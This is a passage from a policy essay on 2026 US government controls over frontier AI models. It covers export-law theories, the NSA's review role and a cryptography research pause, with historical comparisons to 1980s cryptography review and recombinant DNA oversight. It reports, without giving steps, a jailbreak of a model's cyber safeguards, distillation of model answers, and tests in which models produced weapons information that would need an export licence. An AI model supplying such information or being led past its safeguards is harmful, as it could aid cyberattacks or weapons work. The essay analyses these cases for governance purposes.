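A 2016 BIS rule explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release" of technology, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so by this test nothing has been released.

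BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, since a foreign customer who runs calculations on an American company's servers does not receive the servers' software. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not already cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

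Ordinary software offers another comparison. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The definition of a deemed export covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. If giving a foreign colleague a working program is not a release, letting that colleague use a program on someone else's server hardly seems to be one. This comparison applies only to foreign nationals inside the United States. For users abroad, the main argument is that the model never left the country.

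#### Distillation

The government could reply that others can copy a model's abilities from its answers. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this with its models.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. Both are possible but laborious, and the regulations do not treat sharing object code as a release of the source code just because someone could reconstruct it. The comparison may even favour the government, because distillation produces a different model with some of the same skills rather than recovering the original weights. Distillation also takes very many questions, so it could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but not a ban on a foreign student asking for help with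 an essay.

#### Individual answers as exports

Under a different theory, which does not rely on the word "release", a model's answer might itself be an export if it gives a foreign user instructions for building a controlled item. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using such items. Rozenshtein raises this possibility for answers that would help an adversary carry out cyberattacks.

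Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export rules apply to the content of information, whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. It reports tests in which the Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in military export rules, put plain questions, with no jailbreaks, to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably need an export licence. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the results establish that the legal problem exists but provide little evidence of how dangerous the answers are.

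The article also argues that the regulations' exemption for public information does not cover everything a model tells users, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and an answer to one user is not a publication. It treats the company, rather than the user, as the exporter responsible for the answer, because the company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even when a user tricks the model.

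Compliance is difficult. Experts can need hours to decide whether a single document is controlled, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location. A model would have to make the same decision within seconds about a user who may be lying. The internationally agreed rules are also narrower than the theory suggests, and they fit general-purpose models badly. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, points out that technology controls attach to particular listed items and apply only to information "required" for the item's controlled performance.

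In any case, Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory. It restricted the two models by name and mentioned no category of answers. The table below lists the possible theories.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights sent abroad | Anyone abroad who receives a copy | A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Weights opened to foreign nationals in the United States | Mainly the developer's foreign staff | It could shut out researchers who are needed to fix the model |
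| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has held that potential access is not a release |
| Individual answers | Foreign users who obtain controlled information | No developer can reliably classify each answer and check each user |

Sanctions law would have been no easier to use. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such materials. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

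### The case for the order and the case against it

The government's best argument is that the threat was urgent. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with a system that could find and exploit software flaws at an expert level, and officials had just learned of a way past its safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a last resort. On this view, it made sense to stop access before assessing the damage.

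The legal argument is that Congress wrote a broad statute and has long accepted BIS's power to define exports. An enemy intelligence service can also get much of what it wants from a model's answers without having the weights, so a rule that covers only weights would not address the danger the law exists to prevent. This reasoning is persuasive for a Chinese military hacker who asks for help with an attack, but much less so for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, whom the order treated the same way.

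Anthropic disputed the urgency. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government had published no contrary evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

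The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argued that such an order cannot work as an export control. Officials who monitor exported equipment rely on serial numbers and site visits, neither of which is available for a hosted model. People sign up with an email address, they can disguise their location, and an American can forward an answer to someone abroad. Anthropic could comply only by shutting out its American customers as well, although export law does not restrict their use of the models.

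The institute also objected that the government had singled out Anthropic, since it imposed no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same technique reportedly worked there. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk, which made it harder to believe that the order had purely technical grounds. The institute expected other countries to conclude that depending on American models was risky.

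### The lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while one of its customers challenged it in court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that had built its platform around Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked the judge to vacate the order. Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), was that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. The company also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which connects the case to the free-speech disputes over encryption code in the 1990s.

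The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide. Unless a court rules on the question, the next developer to receive such a letter will have to either obey at once or risk prosecution on an untested point of law.

### What Commerce could reuse and what it lacked

The old export control system let the government act quickly because it was already in force, with criminal penalties and an online portal for licence applications. The government used it to get two models off the market in one evening. In an essay that same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous, but Congress had not created that power.

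It also gave officials a strong position in negotiations. By 30 June Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models and computing power for their research. In the 1990s software companies had weakened their encryption to get export approval. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, but in both cases the government used export controls to change a product's design.

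There was less evidence of technical judgement inside the licensing system. Amazon discovered the jailbreak, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a different office in the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that both versions were extremely strong. Lutnick's announcement, which Miller quoted, credited BIS's "evaluation of the diversion risks". In the goods trade, diversion means that an item ends up with the wrong buyer, whereas the worry about Fable 5 was what an ordinary user could get it to do. BIS had help even in its core work on chips. Its press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

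Nor was there a public standard for when a model becomes too dangerous to export. An encryption company in 1995 knew that a 40-bit key would usually pass, but an AI developer in 2026 had no such number. The four House members asked Lutnick what criteria would lead him to lift the restrictions and whether he had tested other companies' models in the same way. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one based on four questions:

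- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker still need?
- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

The most basic problem is still how to define an export. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a hosted model gives users across the border access to a capability while the technology stays where it is. BIS faced a similar problem in November, when it wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. It avoided the question of whether renting is an export by requiring a licence for the chips themselves, which someone had to ship to the data centre. Access to a hosted model involves no such shipment for BIS to license.

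## The National Security Agency as reviewer, from cryptography papers to AI models

The Commerce Department can require licences, but it has few people who can judge what an AI model is able to do. The National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, employs many of the government's best code-breakers but has little legal power over private research. It has twice tried to make up for this by asking outsiders to show it their work early. Around 1980 it asked to see academic papers on cryptography. In 2026 it asked to see AI models, and then the mathematics those models produced.

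### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the professional society that its publications on encryption might violate arms export law. That October, the society was to hold a symposium at Cornell University, where Martin Hellman of Stanford and two of his students planned to present new work on cryptography. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had published the principles of public-key cryptography a year earlier.

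Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at Science magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, an IEEE official had forwarded the letter to members without comment, and copies reached the press. Bobby Inman, who had become NSA director the day Meyer wrote the letter, denied that the agency was trying to suppress scholarship. He pointed to a Senate finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

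Stanford's lawyer thought that publishing was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the students speak, because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. The students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who tells this story in Stanford's alumni magazine, adds that Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, but they would not tell him.

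The government did use legal orders to keep two inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. In 1978 it sent such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The Patent Office gave no reasons or end date and did not tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received an order covering an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

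### Inman turns to negotiation

Inman was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, since he thought almost nobody except governments and drug dealers bought it. He went to California to ask them why. The researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them.

An internal NSA panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary measures. He seems to have tried legislation first, with a bill similar to the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA's declassified history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control over commerce or research.

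The agency also had some influence through public funding. In 1977 an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, agreed to send the NSA proposals on cryptography for comment. The NSF required reasons for any objection and kept the final decision. The NSA had already missed the most important case when it approved a grant that Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later used to develop RSA, the first widely used public-key system. Corrigan-Gibbs reports a complaint in the agency's history that the proposal was too general for NSA reviewers to notice the threat.

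In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the results of two new proposals, from Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman, would harm national security. It suggested that they talk to the agency about funding instead. Landau notes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the dispute reached the front page of The New York Times, and compares it with biologists' loss of freedom under the recombinant DNA rules of 1976. The NSF funded both men anyway. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to sixty days during a review. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

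### How the Study Group's review worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers. They lacked the security clearances to properly assess the need for secrecy, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

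The group's 1981 proposal worked as follows:

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies and announced which subjects it wanted to see.
2. An author sent a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returned it promptly and explained, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delay it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could go to a five-person committee. The NSA's director chose two members and the President's science adviser chose three.
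5. The author and the journal then decided whether to comply.

Davida, the target of the 1978 secrecy order, was the group's only dissenting member. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that could be used against real systems, and that a voluntary procedure could be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It saw a security problem in two and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The burden on researchers was light, but the benefit to national security is harder to see. Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA had all published their main ideas before the procedure existed. Wallerstein reports that the NSA worried about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through, partly because journals received manuscripts at the same time as the agency.

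The procedure lasted about a decade. Inman later said that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had explained in 1982 that it could work because only a few dozen people did this research, most of them knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency also understood the subject, and few papers caused it trouble. As commercial demand grew, the field did not stay that small.

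Inman also came to think he had overestimated the danger. Foreign users adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than he feared. Looking back in 2014, he said he would have been more interested in how soon researchers could make good encryption available to American companies.

### NIST, the NSA and Dual_EC

Once it was clear that the public sided with the academics, the NSA relied more on research funding and technical standards. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets the encryption standards for civilian government systems, and most companies follow them. In the 1970s the NSA tried to persuade IBM, which had designed the Data Encryption Standard, to cut the standard's key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly called the accusation that the NSA had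 weakened the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs concludes from declassified documents that Inman's denial was misleading at best.

Congress tried to separate the two roles in the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act made NIST responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems, but NIST could still draw on the NSA for technical help. NIST's dependence on that help is the background to the Dual_EC affair.

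Encryption programs use random numbers to create keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST issued a standard that included Dual_EC, a random-number generator from the NSA. It used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. From a secret number *s*, the generator output most of one coordinate of the point *sQ*, then used a coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

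This is safe only if nobody knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. Someone who knows *e* can reconstruct *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying *sQ* by *e* gives *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have known *e* from the start and that outsiders could not check.

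In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had inserted a weakness into a standard. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC that month and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *e*, but the affair damaged NIST as well, because cryptographers had relied on it to be independent. The NSA is still "generally mistrusted", according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), which adds that many cryptographers regard the agency as a malicious actor.

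NIST now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so AI, like cryptography, has both a civilian reviewer and the NSA. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting of the tests.

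### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA the larger role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies sixty days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", but must first consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The order lists NIST among those to be consulted on the wider programme, but not on this decision.

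The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

- ask whether a model in development meets the definition
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model
- work with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump refused to sign it. David Sacks said the shorter period let companies take part without delaying their releases. The order's clause against mandatory licensing also covers preclearance.

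Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* points out that developers can decline to share a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that companies could neither see nor contest the benchmark. "You can't decline the label," he wrote. The order itself attaches no legal duty to the label, but the label could still matter a great deal if other officials use it to decide which models to restrict.

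The Congressional Research Service also noted that major developers might refuse to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It was unclear which organisations would do the technical work and what resources they would have.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders know the outline given in the order but not the threshold, the tests or the consequences of declining.

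### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

The clearest public example of government influence over a release came before the framework existed. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 and said the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

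The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need government permission in practice. The government influences who gets a model early and when the public gets it, and the June export letter to Anthropic showed what might happen to a company that refused. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one president can exercise this power in secret and without explicit authority from Congress.

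The opposing case relies on the order's wording and OpenAI's consent. In July the Congressional Research Service said the order stopped short of formal licensing, which is legally correct. But VandeHei reported in December that the administration had privately rejected or pulled back several models, and he approvingly compared the NSA's work to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or the officials who made the decisions, so his report supports the critics' description but does not show how often the government intervenes.

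A formal licensing law might in some ways suit developers better than an informal request. It would normally include criteria, deadlines and a route to court, which the judges in *Bernstein* found missing from the encryption rules. An informal request has none of these protections, and a company that agrees to such a request has little to challenge.

### The cryptography pause

By the summer of 2026, AI models were finding new attacks on cryptography. In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

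Later findings were more sensitive. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. The next day NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards.

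In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

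The evidence for a pause comes from anonymous sources. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two people who said that three companies had stopped this research at the NSA's request. Earlier reports by other news organisations had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Public position | What Reuters' sources said |
|---|---|---|
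| Anthropic | Restricted access to its findings; announced no pause | Paused, since October according to one source |
| OpenAI | Signed the same statement; Altman said the government was right to decide how such work is done | Paused |
| Google | Did not respond to Reuters | Paused; its research had practically stopped in November |

VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic published research on post-quantum mathematics on 30 November. The work may predate the request or fall outside it, so its publication does not disprove the reports.

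Reuters' sources described further proposals that the NSA had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA would also see significant findings first, which would resolve its objection to the 1981 procedure, under which journals received papers at the same time as the agency. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

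### How the two episodes compare

In 1981 any author could ignore the NSA's advice, and researchers had helped write the procedure. The companies of 2026 may also have agreed to the pause, but any agreement came a few months after the government had used export law to take two models off the market. The companies' researchers had less say. According to Reuters' sources, the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers.

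**Secrecy.** The Study Group's procedure was public, and so were most of the papers that went through it. In December 2026 the public knew neither the rules nor which algorithms were weak. Soghoian describes how one cryptographer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on common elliptic curves, while the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. Withholding the details makes sense because attackers could use them before organisations have replaced the weak systems. But Soghoian warns that ignorance can also cause harm, because a rushed upgrade can take important systems offline.

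The NSA had expertise in cryptography in both periods, but that expertise had limits. In the 1970s the agency failed to see how much businesses would need encryption. In 2026 the companies brought their discoveries to the government, and the agency depended on them to do so. The benchmark in the June order covers cyber capabilities, and code-breakers have no special ability to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

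The NSA is better placed than it was in 1981 because it has fewer actors to deal with. It can reach the leading American developers with a few phone calls, whereas the old procedure relied on dozens of academics. However, the developers' customers can also use models to look for weaknesses, which is presumably why the NSA wants to restrict those customers too.

**Foreign competition.** Inman worried that foreign governments would adopt encryption published by Americans. The newer concern is that foreign laboratories will make the same discoveries themselves. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The comparison is rough, since the pause covered one field and the estimates concern models in general. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." According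 to VandeHei, intelligence officials worry instead that China might steal the companies' results. That risk is a stronger reason to guard the findings closely than to stop the research.

### The case for and against the NSA

Checking a new attack on encryption requires expert mathematicians who can see all the details and keep them secret. The main argument for using the NSA is that it already has these people, along with secure buildings and long experience of classified work. The agency's behaviour in December also counts in its favour. VandeHei reported that it issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, although a code-breaking agency might have preferred to keep the weaknesses secret.

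The argument against the NSA as reviewer is that its two jobs conflict. It protects American communications, but it also reads foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness is useful for that. Its conduct over the Data Encryption Standard makes the worry reasonable, and Dual_EC adds to it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found, which only people with access to classified information can answer. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign researchers feared the government would classify their work so that they could no longer see it.

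Soghoian proposes that NIST speak for the government and that outside cryptographers receive briefings and be free to talk about them. NIST is more trusted, but its statement of 3 December named no algorithms either, so having it speak for the government would not by itself produce more information. It also would not give companies a way to appeal. The Study Group's five-person committee did offer an appeal, with a majority of its members chosen outside the NSA, and a government could copy that design for AI findings and for the "covered frontier model" label. Members of the AI committee would need the security clearances that the Study Group never had.

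## The recombinant DNA pause, its review committees and their AI imitations

In July 1974, several years before cryptographers agreed to show papers to the NSA, molecular biologists agreed to pause some of their own experiments. The pause ended with a conference the following February. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then built a system of review committees, part of which still operates. People worried about AI have since called for a pause of their own and held a conference at the same centre, but they have copied much less of the committee system.

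### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and worried that the bacteria might spread cancer genes to people. Berg was indignant but dropped that part of the work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique much easier. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists kept phoning Berg for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they had not thought about the risks.

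Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and Berg became chairman of its committee. In the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when they did not already have it
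- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria.

The letter advised caution about joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA but did not ask anyone to stop doing it. It also asked NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

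About 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists came to that meeting, at Asilomar in February 1975. The scientists argued for days over risks nobody could measure. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause with or without rules. On the last evening the lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident, which Berg said "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers wrote their proposals overnight, and nearly everyone accepted them in the morning.

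The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. It advised deferring a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and those with toxin genes. The scientists had realised that they could breed weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. Using these bacteria would make many experiments safer, so the scientists did not have to choose between banning the work and accepting the original risk.

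NIH's new advisory committee adopted interim rules based on the statement the day after the conference, and federally funded laboratories could resume work.

### Why scientists kept to the pause

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists "universally observed" the pause, although many had protested against it. Grace's (2015) study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Asilomar Conference*, also found that everyone complied.

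One reason is that the pause proposed in the letter was limited. Laboratories could continue most of their work, including the majority of recombinant DNA experiments, which fell outside the two types. The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists knew that a meeting in early 1975 would discuss what to do next, so they were not putting off experiments indefinitely.

The field was also small, and its leaders were stopping their own work. Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the easier technique, signed the letter. Baltimore set aside polio studies that used the new methods. A biologist who ignored the pause would have had to explain that decision to colleagues who reviewed papers and grant applications.

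NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA projects. In 1974 it had no formal rules on the subject to enforce, but scientists were used to following the advice of its committees and knew that it could withhold money later. There was also little commercial pressure, because the new techniques had no practical application yet, according to the Asilomar statement.

It is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most, because they all occurred together. Influenza researchers also announced a voluntary pause in 2012, but their field was also small and relied heavily on public money.

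### The guidelines and the committees

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency funding most of the research should not also regulate it. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, preferred guidelines to a law because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

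Revising the 1976 guidelines was slow at first because they included no procedure for it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the national committee, suggests in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this omission may have caused more trouble than the strictness of the original rules. A new edition in December 1978 added a procedure. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and the director made the final decision.

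This national body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, consisted mainly of scientists until late 1978. NIH then added 14 members, six of whom were not biologists, after pressure from the health secretary, Joseph Califano. Fredrickson feared that lay members would not understand the science, but he later supported the change because it had eased the political conflict.

Institutional biosafety committees handled most of the routine oversight. Each university or research institute had its own committee, which reviewed local projects and checked that researchers followed the rules. This let the national committee concentrate on general policy and the more difficult cases.

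NIH loosened its rules quickly once experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* had caused no harm. About 80% of studies used this strain, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for some of these studies and let many researchers notify only their local committee. In July 1981 it exempted work with the strain from the guidelines.

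That year Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with another scientist to make the guidelines voluntary and remove all penalties. After considering several versions, the national committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for one that relaxed the rules further but kept them binding on institutions with NIH funding.

#### The funding sanction

NIH used its financial power against Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 Cline used recombinant DNA techniques without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. An NIH investigation found that he had broken both the guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. Walters reports that the penalties affected Cline's existing grants and his ability to get new ones for three years. Although the experiments took place abroad, Cline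 still depended on American research money.

#### Companies outside the rules

NIH did not have this power over companies that did not take its grants. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. None became law.

Accounts differ on why companies followed the guidelines anyway. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies used their regulatory powers to compel them. Johnson, writing at the time, says most companies chose to comply. Johnson's account is more convincing, because in 1980 a senator was still trying to require organisations outside the NIH rules to report their work to the government. The companies may have hoped cooperation would make a stricter law less likely.

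Genentech and Eli Lilly were among the companies that voluntarily sent proposals to the national committee. The committee normally met in public, so it had to decide whether to close meetings that involved trade secrets. Public review of AI models poses the same difficulty, since discussing a model's weaknesses could reveal commercial secrets and help attackers.

#### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

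Fredrickson saw the committee's review of industrial projects as temporary, lasting only until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies had built up their own expertise. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided biotechnology products among existing agencies. The FDA was responsible for food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture for plants and some animal products, and the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides and certain other microbes. NIH continued to oversee the research it funded.

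The agencies relied mainly on laws that predated genetic engineering. The framework's premise was that regulators should consider what a product is and how people will use it, and not impose special rules just because it was made with a new technique.

This approach suits AI in a medical device, which the FDA can assess for a particular use. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, since the same model can write software, give medical advice and search for weaknesses in encryption. Even so, the US government has divided some of the work among existing bodies, with the Commerce Department using export law and the NSA judging cyber capabilities. But the government has not published its framework for AI models, whereas a biotechnology company could read the 1986 framework to find out which agency to approach.

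### Cambridge's citizen review

The national rules also allowed local ones. In the summer of 1976, after Harvard proposed a new laboratory for genetic research, the Cambridge city council voted for a three-month halt to recombinant DNA experiments and set up a citizens' review board. The members included a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist.

The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. It also held a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. The ordinance that followed in February 1977 largely adopted the NIH guidelines but added regular inspections and a city biohazards committee. Similar groups worked on local rules in other university towns, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego.

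Berg travelled the country trying to prevent what he called "pre-emptive strikes" by local politicians. His fears proved unfounded in Cambridge, which became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the necessary trust. The ordinance may have helped, but companies also had a strong reason to settle near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The case at least shows that a board of non-specialists could learn enough to write workable rules, and that binding rules did not drive the industry away.

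### What remains of the committees

The national committee had finished most of its original task by about 1982. It then turned to human gene therapy, reviewing proposed trials in public. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish it and leave approvals to the FDA, which had legal authority over them. Scientific societies and others objected, and the committee survived.

In April 2019, NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials and renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NIH 2019). NIH said the change brought the committee closer to its original mandate as an open forum on the science, safety and ethics of emerging biotechnologies. In the 1970s, however, the committee had also drafted rules that NIH could enforce by withdrawing grants.

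The local committees still review experiments. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the minutes of the committees' meetings (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025), and NIH publishes the members' names.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend review from recombinant or synthetic genetic material to other laboratory biohazards, including natural pathogens. Each local committee would need at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. Institutions would have to publish incident reports and tell NIH about serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as they knew of them.

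The draft would also remove some controls. NIH's table of the changes (2026) shows that a single committee member could approve certain lower-risk experiments, which the current rules do not allow. The draft would no longer cover genetically modified plants. The comment period ended on 19 October, and NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) had scheduled the final policy for the fall.

The financial sanction remains, and it extends beyond NIH's own projects because an institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its relevant research, whoever paid for it. A company without NIH funding would only be encouraged to follow the same principles.

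#### Could these committees review AI?

The draft's definition of a "novel agent" includes organisms that scientists create by combining synthetic biology with AI. If a researcher used an AI model to design a virus and wanted to make it in a laboratory, the local committee would have to review the experiment. NIH would also have to approve it if no suitable containment level existed.

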